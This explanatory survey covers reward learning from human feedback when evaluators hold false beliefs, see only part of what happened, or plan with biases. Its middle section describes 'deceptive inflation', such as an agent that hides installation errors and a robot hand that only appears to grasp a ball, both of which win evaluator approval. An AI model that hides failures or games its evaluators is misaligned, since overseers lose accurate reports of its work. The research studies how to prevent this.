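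The study with real people used a robot that buys coffee and takes it to an office. On rainy days it can carry an umbrella, but it may then spill the coffee. One group saw a wheeled robot and the other a humanoid, and both watched the same seven clips. Gong and Zhang used few clips so that people would not learn much about the robot while rating it. They recruited twenty people per group through Mechanical Turk and kept twelve in each after removing careless or very quick responses.

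Before seeing the clips, people answered two questions on a five-point scale.

| Question | Wheeled robot | Humanoid | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much likelier is a spill with the umbrella? | 2.92 | 3.58 | 0.047 |
| How much do you care about the robot getting wet? | 2.83 | 3.67 | 0.027 |

People thought the humanoid was more likely to spill the coffee, but in the researchers' set-up it was less likely to. From the ratings, GeReL inferred that people both expected more spills from the humanoid and cared more about keeping it dry, which agrees with the survey. When GeReL instead assumed that people's beliefs were correct, it inferred that they cared less about keeping the humanoid dry.

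This is encouraging but weak evidence. GeReL had to get two directions right, which random guessing would do one time in four, and the groups were very small. The study also didn't hold the goal constant, since the robot's appearance changed what people cared about as well as what they believed. Two survey questions had already revealed both differences, so there was little need to infer them in a task this simple.

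Gong and Zhang acknowledge that different combinations of reward and belief can explain the same ratings, and that learning the dynamics makes this problem worse. In response to a general impossibility result about irrational agents, they say that GeReL fixes in advance how goals and beliefs turn into ratings. That removes one source of ambiguity, but the inferred goals and beliefs still depend on the priors.

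### Is joint inference impractical?

Two years after GeReL, Gong and Zhang called joint inference impractical and used surrogates instead. Their criticism is fair for GeReL itself. A full table of believed dynamics for 49 squares and four actions has 9,604 entries, and doubling the grid's width and height multiplies that number by 16. The algorithm also has to solve a planning problem for every sample of goals and beliefs. For a robot with continuous joint angles, a finite table can't list the believed dynamics for every state.

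Yet Gong (2022), in *What Do You Want Me To Do?*, the dissertation that repeats the charge, also contains an attempt to overcome it. The method, PrefBias, learns from pairwise choices and replaces the tables with two neural networks, one for the reward and one for the believed dynamics. Both are Bayesian networks, which learn a distribution over their own parameters instead of single values. PrefBias scores a clip, apart from a term for the starting state, by

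$$\sum_{t} \left[ r(s_t,a_t) + \log p_b(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) \right]$$

where $p_b$ is the believed dynamics. People supposedly prefer clips that contain more reward and that look more plausible to them.

This is a questionable account of how people choose. The score contains no estimate of the future, so someone who thinks the bridge is slippery has no reason to object to a clip that ends just after the robot turns onto it. They would object only to a clip of a successful crossing, because it would surprise them. The two terms are also hard to tell apart, which is a familiar problem. If the bridge is sound, every clip of the crossing shows the same result, so the choices determine only the sum of the reward and $\log 0.7$.

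Gong compared PrefBias in five simulated tasks with PEBBLE, a preference-learning method that assumes people's beliefs are correct, and with an ordinary algorithm trained on the true reward. In two navigation tasks, PrefBias matched the algorithm trained on the true reward after 800 comparisons. PEBBLE's robot took the sandy route that the person wrongly favoured or made a long detour around a pit it could safely have passed close by. PrefBias also did much better than PEBBLE at making a one-legged robot hop, though its results varied widely. With a running robot, it came closer than PEBBLE to the best possible performance.

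Both methods failed on a lunar lander with a wind that the person didn't know about. The lander's state has only eight variables, compared with 14 for the hopper and 18 for the runner, so the number of dimensions can't fully explain the failures. The kind of mistake may also matter. With the hopper and the runner, the simulated person only thought the machine was a little more reliable than it was.

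PrefBias also learned better when it started from the prior that people's beliefs are a distorted version of the true dynamics than when it started from random beliefs. That prior is reasonable for someone who is slightly wrong about the dynamics, but it may help less with someone who has completely misunderstood them, which is when correcting for beliefs matters most.

*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reaches a similar position using demonstrations. It extends joint estimation from tabular problems to high-dimensional ones by replacing exact calculations with samples. But it needs to constrain both the reward and the dynamics, because otherwise a learner cannot distinguish a person who values an outcome highly from one who is too optimistic about reaching it. These results suggest that joint estimation is becoming easier to compute, but that the data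 still allow more than one explanation. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) proposes also using models of belief to interpret reward functions that people write by hand, since those too reflect what the writer expects the machine to do.

None of these methods has been shown to separate real people's beliefs from their goals in a complex task. PrefBias used only simulated choosers, and GeReL's study with people involved a handful of yes-or-no features. Collecting more judgments from each person would not straightforwardly fix this. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on learning people's suboptimality, including that of Reddy and colleagues, assumes that a person's policy stays the same. But someone who compares 800 clips of a robot is likely to learn how it moves, so their last answers may reflect different beliefs from their first.

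## What if the person cannot see everything that happened?

Bootstrapped return separates a person's goals from their expectations only if the rewards depend on things the person can see, and often they don't. Cameras have blind spots, and a chatbot that searches the web shows its user an answer but little of what it read. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early OpenAI experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. On video, the hand sometimes seemed to hold the ball when it was only in front of the ball, and the evaluators approved. They were wrong about what had happened in the clip itself, so a better guess about the future would not have helped.

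### Judging a clip by what probably happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, adapt the standard choice model to such cases. The events in a clip $c$ produce observations $o$, which are all the person sees. From these the person forms a belief $B(c \mid o)$, which gives a probability to each sequence of events that might lie behind them. They judge the observations by the expected return,

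$$\bar G(o) = \sum_{c} B(c \mid o)\, G(c)$$

and choose between two sets of observations by the usual logistic formula, with $\bar G$ as the score. The clips are complete episodes, so nothing that follows them matters. The belief can be any probability distribution, including a badly mistaken one.

Suppose a camera shows the robot handing over a parcel but not whether the contents are broken. An intact delivery is worth 5 points, a broken one −5 and no delivery 0. The person thinks 80% of handovers are intact, so they value a handover at $0.8 \times 5 - 0.2 \times 5 = 3$ points. They prefer a clip of a handover to a clip without a delivery about 95% of the time, whether or not the parcel is broken.

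The standard algorithm has the robot's full record, including the breakage, and treats the choices as if the person had seen that record too. It finds that people pick broken deliveries over no delivery 95% of the time, so it gives a broken delivery 3 points. More generally, if $O(c)$ is what the person sees of clip $c$, the algorithm learns

$$G_{\text{obs}}(c) = \bar G(O(c))$$

Lang and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons lead to this function, up to a constant, as long as the same events always produce the same observations. A robot trained on it maximises how good its behaviour looks. The function gives intact and broken deliveries the same value, so the robot will handle parcels carelessly if that saves any effort. Direct preference optimisation has the same problem.

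This would not happen if the person knew the exact policy behind the clips and the true dynamics, and reasoned correctly from them. Their overestimates and underestimates would then cancel on average. A robot that became careless would gain nothing, because the person would start to expect more breakages. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. It would also leave little need for the clips, since such a person could evaluate the policy without watching anything.

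### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The two possible errors about a clip are

$$E^{+}(c) = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(c) - G(c)), \qquad E^{-}(c) = \max(0,\; G(c) - G_{\text{obs}}(c))$$

where $E^{+}$ is how far the person overestimates the clip and $E^{-}$ is how far they underestimate it. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if, compared with the truly best policy, it looks better and has a larger average overestimation. The definition does not require any intention to deceive. A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a smaller average underestimation than the best policy but also a lower true return. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail. The supervisor learns more about that work, but there is no time left to plan the next steps.

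They prove that at least one of these failures occurs whenever the observations are deterministic, the learned policy is not truly the best, and the best policy does not look the best. A policy's apparent return equals its true return plus its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. If the learned policy is worse than the best one but looks better, people must either overestimate it more than the best one, which makes it a case of deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which makes it a case of overjustification.

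One of the paper's examples can produce either failure. A software agent installs graphics drivers, which earns 1 point. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. Success earns 10 points and failure loses 5. The agent can also run the CUDA installation with error messages switched off, but then failure loses 6 points because the person dislikes hidden errors. The person sees only the log. If the log shows the driver installation but contains nothing about CUDA, the agent may have stopped, or it may have failed and hidden the error.

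Suppose the person thinks these two explanations are equally likely. Stopping is worth 1 point in total and a hidden failure is worth −5, so the silent log looks worth −2 on average. A log with a visible error is worth −4. The person therefore prefers the silent log about 88% of the time. Someone who could see that the silent log hid a failure would prefer it only 27% of the time.

The table compares the agent's options after it has installed the drivers. In the first case, the CUDA installation succeeds 50% of the time, and when the log shows nothing, the person believes there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure. In the second case, the installation succeeds 10% of the time, and the person believes the chance of a hidden failure is 90%.

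| Option | True return, first case | Apparent return, first case | True return, second case | Apparent return, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

The first case leads to deceptive inflation. The agent should try the installation openly, but it hides errors because that looks better to the person, who overestimates its performance by 1.5 points on average. The second case leads to overjustification. The agent should stop, but a silent log now looks so suspicious to the person that the agent makes an attempt that will probably fail, to show that it is hiding nothing.

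Making the judge more suspicious only partly solves the problem. With these rewards, suspicion above five in six makes hiding errors look worse than logging them. But when the installation succeeds less than a third of the time, stopping is actually best, and no level of suspicion makes it look best. This is because an agent that hides its errors leaves the same silent log as one that stops if the installation fails, and looks much better if it succeeds.

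### What if the learner knows the person's beliefs?

The standard algorithm goes wrong because it assumes that the person saw everything. Lang and colleagues therefore ask what a learner could infer if it knew exactly what the person believes after each set of observations. In the parcel example, the belief forms a matrix with a row for each thing the camera can show (a handover or no handover) and a column for each thing that can happen (an intact delivery, a broken delivery or no delivery). Multiplying it by the returns gives the values that determine the choices:

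$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 5 \\ -5 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The learner cannot work out the three unknown returns from the two numbers on the right, because adding any multiple of $(1, -4, 0)$ to the returns leaves those numbers unchanged. For example, the returns $(2.5, 5, 0)$ also give 3 and 0. They fit every choice perfectly, but a robot that maximised them would break every parcel it could.

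A robot's *regret* is the true return it loses by following such a policy instead of the best one. Here the regret is 10 points per delivery, but it could be arbitrarily large given the same choices. Somebody whose true returns were $(105, -405, 0)$ would choose the same way, and a robot that broke their parcels would have a regret of 510 points per delivery. This can happen when the robot controls the outcomes that the person cannot tell apart. If breakages instead happened purely by chance, 20% of the time, a handover would be worth 3 points on average under every compatible set of returns, and the ambiguity would do no harm.

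The general theorem states that a return function $\tilde G$ is compatible with all the choices exactly when

$$\tilde G = G + G' + \text{constant}, \qquad G' \in \ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$$

The *kernel* of the belief matrix, $\ker B$, contains every change to the returns that leaves the expected returns the same, such as the multiples of $(1, -4, 0)$. The matrix $\Gamma$ turns a reward for each state into a return for each clip, and its *image*, $\operatorname{im} \Gamma$, contains every return function that some reward function can produce. Lang and colleagues call the overlap of $\ker B$ and $\operatorname{im} \Gamma$ the *ambiguity*. Unlike potential shaping, a change from this overlap can alter which policy is best.

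The ambiguity can disappear even when the person cannot tell some events apart, because clips share states and so their returns are connected. For example, an agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a package of numerical tools. By default it logs only errors, so a silent log could mean that it stopped after Python or that it installed NumPy successfully. The learner can work out the return for stopping after Python from unambiguous logs. It takes the return for installing Python and then failing to install NumPy, subtracts the return for failing without Python, and adds the return for doing nothing. The other rewards cancel, which leaves the return for stopping after Python. The learner can then use the value the person gives to the silent log to work out the return for installing NumPy successfully with default logging.

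Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated person. They ran each installation task with two settings and compared ordinary learning with learning that used a correct model of the person's beliefs. Ordinary learning chose the wrong policy in all four cases. Learning with the correct model solved both NumPy cases but only one of the two CUDA cases, and the researchers attribute the CUDA success to luck. Even when the learner knows exactly what the person believes, the CUDA task remains partly ambiguous, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. The learner can therefore give a very high reward to success with error messages off, as long as it lowers the reward for success with them on to match. An agent trained on that reward hides its errors.

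Modelling the person's beliefs correctly can even lead to worse behaviour than ordinary learning does. In another of the paper's examples, this happens if the algorithm picks certain return functions that are compatible with the data. The data don't favour one compatible function over another, so the result depends on how the algorithm chooses among them.

Random noise in what the person sees is less of an obstacle than something they can never see. If the observations are only noisy, and the person reasons correctly and rules nothing out in advance, their choices can determine the return function even when the learner doesn't know what they saw each time. For example, a camera that sometimes blurs may cause less trouble in the long run than a sharp one that never shows the inside of the parcel.

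### Modelling what people notice

Outside small examples, nobody forms a probability for every sequence of events that might lie behind a video. Lang and Forré suggest that people think in *features*, such as whether a piece of code works or whether a story is scary. Let $\lambda(c)$ list how strongly each feature is really present in a clip, and let $\varepsilon(o)$ list how strongly the person believes each is present. If $w$ holds the value the person places on each feature, the true return and the person's judgment are

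$$G(c) = \lambda(c) \cdot w, \qquad \bar G(o) = \varepsilon(o) \cdot w$$

The learner should use the believed features to infer $w$ from the person's feedback, then use the true features to score behaviour. In most of the paper, the feedback is a numerical rating instead of a choice.

One of their examples concerns a person who reviews code. Four features matter: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The person reviews four pieces of code, and the table shows how strongly they believe each feature is present:

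| Code | Vulnerabilities | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First piece | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second piece | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Third piece | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Fourth piece | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The fourth piece contains a vulnerability, but the person misses it. The column for vulnerabilities is therefore all zeros, so we can't learn from the ratings how much the person minds them. A reward function that encourages vulnerabilities would fit the ratings perfectly.

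If we add a fifth piece of code whose vulnerability the person does spot, with the row $(1, 0, 0, 1)$, the ratings determine all four values, even though the person still misses the other vulnerability. If they value validity at 3 and a vulnerability at −5, they rate the code with the vulnerability they noticed at −2 and the code with the one they missed at 3. A learner that ignores the person's beliefs treats these two pieces of code as having identical features, despite their different ratings. Its best fit gives both a rating of 0.5, which halves the penalty for a vulnerability to −2.5. A learner that accounts for what the person noticed recovers the −5.

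Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if the feedback determines the return function without ambiguity. They prove that a model is complete if the true features of every possible clip are a weighted sum of the believed features in the data. If the learner knows nothing in advance about $w$, the condition is also necessary. In practice, people must sometimes believe that each kind of problem is present, but they need not notice it every time, and their belief can be wrong. A false alarm about a vulnerability reveals how much they mind vulnerabilities just as well as a real discovery does, provided the learner knows that they believed it.

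Prior knowledge can make up for missing observations. In another example, a hand has to press a button on a two-by-two grid, and the person sees the grid only from below, so they cannot always tell whether the hand is level with the button, above it or below it. Some ambiguity remains if the learner allows mirror-image arrangements to have different rewards, but it disappears if the learner assumes that orientation doesn't matter and that only pressing can earn a reward. These assumptions seem harmless here, but a false one would rule out the true reward.

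### How errors in the belief model affect the reward

Any real belief model will be partly wrong. How much the error matters depends on how well the observations distinguish the possible events. Suppose the camera that watches the parcels also has a microphone. The person thinks a parcel is intact with a probability of 90% after a quiet handover and 30% after a thud. With the original returns, the two kinds of handover look worth 4 and −2. The learner divides this difference of 6 by the difference in probability, 0.6, and correctly infers that an intact parcel is worth 10 points more than a broken one. If its belief model uses 32% instead of 30%, it infers a difference of 10.3 points.

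If thuds hardly changed the person's mind, the same mistake would cause a much larger error. With probabilities of 90% and 85%, the two kinds of handover differ by only 0.5 points. A learner that mistakes the 85% for 87% divides 0.5 by 0.03 and infers a gap of 16.7 points.

Lang and colleagues prove a general version. If there is no ambiguity and the error in the belief matrix has a sufficiently small size $\rho$, then the error in the inferred return function is at most

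$$\rho \cdot \lVert G \rVert \cdot Q$$

where $\lVert G \rVert$ is the size of the true return function and $Q$ depends on the belief matrix. Small errors in the beliefs thus cause only small errors in the returns, but $Q$ can be very large when the matrix comes close to being ambiguous, as it does when thuds hardly matter.

Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study errors that build up over a clip. Their learner has an estimated model of the dynamics and of how hidden states produce observations. At each step, it predicts the next hidden state and then corrects the prediction with the new observation. Errors in the model enter at every step, and old errors carry over. For one family of models, they prove that the expected error in the belief after $t$ steps is at most

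$$\frac{1-\alpha^t}{1-\alpha} \cdot F \left( \delta_{\text{obs}} + \frac{3 - 2\kappa_{\text{obs}}}{2}\, \delta_{\text{dyn}} \right), \qquad \alpha = (1-\kappa_{\text{dyn}})(4 - 3\kappa_{\text{obs}})$$

as long as $\alpha$ is below 1. Here $\delta_{\text{obs}}$ and $\delta_{\text{dyn}}$ are the errors in the parameters for the observations and the dynamics, and $F$ limits the size of the features in the model. The number $\kappa_{\text{dyn}}$ measures how far the predictions for the next state overlap when the process starts from different states, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical predictions. The number $\kappa_{\text{obs}}$ measures the same for the observations that different states produce. If $\kappa_{\text{dyn}}$ is 0.8 and $\kappa_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.5, then $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the accumulated error never exceeds twice the error that enters in one step.

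The condition on $\alpha$ requires the effects of past states to fade quickly, which excludes many of the hidden facts that matter most. A broken parcel stays broken and an intact one usually stays intact, so the predictions from these two states hardly overlap and $\kappa_{\text{dyn}}$ is close to zero. Then $\alpha$ is either close to 1, which makes the bound very loose, or above 1, where the theorem gives no guarantee. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a learner might still do well with parcels.

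To get from beliefs to rewards, Zolnouri and Cayci assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features. An error in the belief shifts the expected features at each step in proportion to the error, and these shifts add up over the clip. The resulting bound on the reward error has three parts. The first comes from the limited number of comparisons and vanishes as that number grows. The second comes from errors in the belief, and more comparisons remove it only if the learner's model of the world also improves. The third comes from a mathematical adjustment that keeps the estimate stable when the data contain little information about some features.

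These errors are the learner's, since Zolnouri and Cayci assume that people choose according to exact beliefs, which the learner reconstructs imperfectly. If the learner could estimate a mistaken person's beliefs to a known accuracy, inferring rewards from those beliefs should work in much the same way. But the bound on belief errors doesn't guarantee this accuracy, because it limits how far the learner's estimate is from what a well-informed observer would believe.

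### Where could a belief model come from?

One option is to assume that people reason correctly from what they see. Lang and colleagues describe how to compute such a person's beliefs by updating them after each observation. The calculation needs the dynamics, the way events produce observations, and the person's initial expectations about the robot's policy. A designer may know what a camera can show, but rarely knows what the person expects of the robot. Zolnouri and Cayci give a procedure for learning the dynamics and the observation process from incomplete records, with guarantees if it starts close enough to the truth. Both methods assume a well-informed observer, whose beliefs will differ from those of a person who misunderstands the robot.

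Lang and colleagues also suggest learning the beliefs from data. For example, a designer could show people clips for which a full record exists and ask what they think happened. But beliefs can differ from person to person, and answers from easy clips may be a poor guide to what people would miss in harder ones.

Lang and Forré propose replacing the list of human features with the internal activations of a *foundation model*, a large model trained on broad data, such as the ones behind chatbots. One version of the model would process the full record of a clip, and another would represent what the person believes after seeing their part of it. The learner would fit a linear reward to the second version's activations to match the person's feedback. The learner would then apply the same reward to the first version's activations to score the robot's behaviour.

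Nobody needs to know the person's exact features if the substitute model *covers* the true one, meaning that it can reproduce every combination of true returns and human judgments that the true model allows. Lang and Forré prove that if a covering model is also complete, any reward in it that fits the feedback gives the correct returns. A model covers the true one if a single linear translation turns its activations into the person's features, both for what happened and for what the person believes happened. Research on sparse autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into features that people can interpret, offers some support for the idea that such a translation exists.

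A richer model is more likely to cover the person's beliefs, but a model that covers them is always at least as ambiguous as the true one, so it may need more varied feedback to become complete. Choices also give less information than ratings, because they determine the person's scores only up to a constant. The unknown constant would not matter if the total strength of the features were the same in every clip, but a foundation model's activations do not normally have this property, so the guarantee fails.

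The hardest part is building the version that represents the person's beliefs. This is easiest when information is missing from what the person saw, so that even a much more capable viewer could not recover it. The designer can then use the same foundation model twice and give it only the person's view while fitting the reward. The only difference from ordinary reward learning is that the usual algorithm would use the full record. In the parcel example, the model would be given the handover but not the breakage, so it could not attach the person's approval to a broken parcel.

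The change is not enough when the evidence is in plain sight and the person overlooks it, as with the vulnerability in the code. A capable model would detect the vulnerability and represent the person as having noticed it too. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think "like a typical human evaluator", fine-tuning it to do so, or using an earlier and less capable version from its training. An earlier version might not miss the same things as people, though. Prompting may change the model's answers without changing the activations that the reward uses, since some studies have found that a model's activations can reveal whether a statement is true even when its output is false. But training a model to imitate people may make its activations more like theirs, since one model trained to predict people's behaviour in experiments developed activations that also helped to predict their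 brain activity. Lang and Forré propose checking the assumption directly, by using sparse autoencoders to see which features the model represents when it imitates the person. In the code example, the check should find no sign of the vulnerability if the imitation is accurate.

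## How can biases and limited planning be built into the model?

A person can see everything in a clip, know exactly how the robot works, and still choose against their own goals. They may plan only a few steps ahead, give in to something pleasant nearby, or expect good luck because they want it. A learner can allow for this by assuming a formula for the bias, learning it from data, or giving less weight to choices it may have affected. Most research on formulas and learned biases uses demonstrations, in which the person acts, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to comparisons.

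### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modelled people who may have false beliefs and who discount the future hyperbolically. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward after a delay $d$ keeps $1/(1+kd)$ of its value, where $k$ sets how impatient the person is. If $k$ is 1 and delays are in days, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further away, they are worth $100/31 = 3.23$ and $110/32 = 3.44$, so the person would rather wait for the $110. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100. An ordinary discount factor never causes such a reversal, because each extra day shrinks every reward by the same proportion.

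People differ in whether they see the reversal coming. A *naive* discounter assumes that they will still want tomorrow what they want today, while a *sophisticated* one predicts their own change of mind. In the model, both value an action $a$ in state $s$ by

$$\mathrm{EU}_d(s,a) = \frac{U(s,a)}{1+kd} + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{EU}_{d+1}(s',a')\right]$$

where $U$ is the immediate reward and $a'$ is the action the person expects to take next. The naive person works out $a'$ with the delay still running. The sophisticated person resets the delay to zero, which is how they will really choose when the time comes.

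In the paper's example, Alice and Beth both walk to lunch and prefer a vegetarian café to a donut shop. Suppose the café is worth 24 points and a donut 10. The short route passes the donut shop after three steps and reaches the café after five, and a detour that avoids the shop takes seven. At the start, the café is worth $24/6 = 4$ and the donut $10/4 = 2.5$, so Alice, who is naive, sets off for the café by the short route. At the shop door, the donut is worth 10 and the café, two steps away, is worth 8, so she eats the donut. Beth, who is sophisticated, knows the short route would end in a donut, which is worth 2.5 to her at the start. The detour is worth $24/8 = 3$, so she takes it.

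Beth's plan depends on her later choices, which depend on what she then expects to do, so it is not obvious that a consistent plan always exists. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that one does in tasks that always end, although the person may have to act randomly if the task has no maximum length.

A learner that allows only for random errors would infer from Alice's walk that she likes donuts or is very careless. Evans and colleagues' learner instead calculates how probable the observed walk is under each combination of preferences, beliefs, impatience, noise and type of discounter on a grid of values. If Alice is naive, she must value the café more than the donut, because she set out for it, but not so much more that she could resist the donut shop.

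The team compared these inferences with those of human judges. In one experiment, 120 people read that the walker knew the area and saw two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café. They rated temptation as the best explanation for both routes, with the walker giving in to it on Alice's route and avoiding it on Beth's. In another experiment, 71 people wrote their own explanations without this background. For each route, they and the model agreed on the top three of four explanations, and both ranked false beliefs (such as not knowing about a closer donut shop) and simple preferences above temptation.

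The last experiment tested whether the most frequent choice has to be the preferred one. Fifty judges saw a walker choose donuts twice and the café once, by the detour. The model gave a probability of 59% that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of the judges thought so. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers a preference for donuts. The agreement is limited evidence, because the 95% interval for the judges, plus or minus 7 points, includes an even split, and the walkers were fictional. The experiments show that the model explains behaviour much as people do, but people's explanations of each other can be wrong, and Evans and colleagues call for a better standard.

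### Changing the Bellman equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, covered a wider range of biases by altering the *Bellman equation*, the standard rule for working out values by planning:

$$V_{i+1}(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\left[ r(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s') \right]$$

Each round of this calculation looks one step further ahead. A short-sighted person either has a smaller discount factor $\gamma$ or stops after a fixed number of rounds. An optimistic person uses the full calculation but replaces the true dynamics $P$ with

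$$P^{\omega}(s' \mid s,a) \propto P(s' \mid s,a)\; e^{\,\omega\left( r(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s') \right)}$$

A positive $\omega$ models an optimist, who thinks good outcomes are more likely than they are, and a negative $\omega$ models a pessimist. Other changes to the equation represent loss aversion, an exaggerated sense of control, and attention only to the most intense moment of an experience.

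Suppose the bridge really is slippery this time and three crossings in ten end in the water. Prompt delivery is worth 5 points and falling in the water −5, so the crossing is worth 2 on average. With $\omega = 0.2$, the optimist puts the chance of success at about 95% instead of 70% and values the crossing at about 4.45. The rest of the road is worth 3, so a realist takes the road and the optimist takes the bridge.

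Unlike a fixed false belief about the surface, optimism depends on the goal. Someone with the same $\omega$ who wanted the robot in the water would overestimate the chance of a slide. A learner that recovered the optimist's believed dynamics in one task could therefore be wrong about them in a task with a different reward.

Chan and colleagues simulated people with each bias and had a learner infer their rewards from demonstrations. They measured its success by *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the learner's final probability for the true reward. Their small random environments had 64 candidate rewards, so a learner that ignores the demonstrations and treats all candidates as equally likely has a loss of $\log 64$, or about 4.2.

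When the learner treated biased people as noisily rational, its loss could be higher than if it had learned nothing. In one of the paper's grids, for example, a small reward is close by and a larger one is further away. A person who plans only four steps ahead doesn't see the larger reward and walks to the small one. The learner assumes that the person considered both, and infers that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one. Since the person makes the same mistake every time, further demonstrations make the learner more confident in the wrong answer, and log loss penalises confident errors heavily.

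### Why can a bias reveal more than rational behaviour?

A person's bias can help the learner infer the reward if the learner knows the bias. In the random environments, every bias except loss aversion had at least one setting at which the learner inferred the reward better than it could from a perfectly rational person.

Rational people often behave the same way under many different goals. In another grid, a rational walker goes around a hole to reach a reward worth 4, whether a smaller reward nearby is worth 1 or nothing. A walker who plans five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward only if it is worth 1. A learner that knows about the short planning horizon can therefore tell whether the smaller reward is worth anything, which it could not learn from the rational walker.

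In a simulated driving task, the driver had to merge into a lane, and the learner had to work out which of four weights the driver placed on speed. The learner's loss started at $\log 4$, about 1.39. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight, so observing that driver reduced the loss by only 0.004. Observing a driver who planned three steps ahead reduced it by 0.696. This is almost exactly $\log 2$, the expected reduction if the driver's behaviour separates the four weights into two pairs. The more short-sighted driver sometimes left the road to overtake, which is bad driving but shows that the driver placed a high weight on speed.

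Chan and colleagues prove that the difference can be as large as possible. Suppose one action is worth 1, 2 or 3 points and the other is worth 0. A rational person always takes the first action, so their choices don't reveal which of the three values it has. A noisily rational person with a coefficient of 1 takes it 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, depending on its value, so a learner that sees enough choices can tell the three values apart. Random errors gave partial return the same advantage in the gambling example, and in both cases the advantage depends on people making errors in exactly the assumed pattern.

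In many cases, a learner given the type of bias but not its strength inferred rewards much better than one that assumed random noise. This held even when the learner modelled short-sightedness as a small discount factor and the person actually planned a fixed number of steps. But the learner does need a precise model to learn more from a biased person than a rational person would reveal. In the driving experiment, it had one because it was given the exact planning horizon. None of the experiments involved real people.

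### Learning the bias from data

Nobody has a precise formula for a real person's biases, and the wrong formula can mislead. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misjudges the time and misses the deadline. A learner that models only hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing.

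Shah and colleagues therefore replaced the formula with a *differentiable planner*, a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Training adjusts the network until it plans as the person does. The learner can then infer the reward by keeping the network fixed and adjusting the reward until the predicted policy matches what the person did. Their network has a rough version of the Bellman calculation built in but learns the details from data.

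Without further assumptions, many combinations of planner and reward would explain the same behaviour. Both of the paper's algorithms assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. One also learns the planner from tasks in which the reward is already known, then infers rewards in other tasks. The other assumes that the person is close to rational. It first trains a network to imitate a simulated rational planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour. Without this initial training, the second algorithm earned only about 3% of the possible reward.

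The team tested the algorithms on 8,000 demonstrations by simulated people in random 14-by-14 grids. The table gives the reward earned by planning with the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum. The noisy versions of each person make random errors when choosing actions. The first four columns show results from the neural network, trained either on a standard assumption or on the person. The last column shows results from exact planning, which ignores any bias.

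| Simulated person | Assumed rational | Assumed noisily rational | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, no rewards known | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive discounter | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Short-sighted | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Noisy naive discounter | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
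| Noisy overconfident | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

Learning the planner beat both standard assumptions on average, but Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed because the network plans imprecisely. For a rational person, inference with the exact planner reached 98% of the maximum, while the learned planners reached less than 90%. They conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the bias.

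Their full results support that conclusion only for people who make no random errors. For those people, the exact planner did better than either learned planner, even when it ignored a real bias. The task partly explains this, because a learner that identifies the best square can send the robot there and needs to know little else. But the exact planner did very badly with several of the people who did make random errors, presumably because it had the wrong level of noise, while the learned planners mostly still worked. Real people make random errors, so the averages in the bottom row may be a better guide than the comparison the team emphasises. Those averages still come from simulated people in small grids, with thousands of demonstrations each.

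### Do these findings apply to comparisons?

None of the experiments by Evans, Chan and Shah's teams used choices between clips. Every planning bias can affect a demonstrator, who has to plan, while a person comparing clips judges behaviour that somebody else has planned. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) studied both demonstrations and comparisons in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. In the appendices to a 2022 version of the paper, they argue that false beliefs about the dynamics clearly affect demonstrations but play no role when a person compares two trajectories that have already happened.

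This is correct if people judge by partial return. But Knox and colleagues found that people also consider a clip's prospects, and the trial with the elf found that beliefs about slippery ground changed choices between routes. As *SP3O* points out, the regret model even assumes that the judge understands all the dynamics. When prospects matter, an altered Bellman equation can supply the value of the clip's last state, which brings the planning bias into the comparison.

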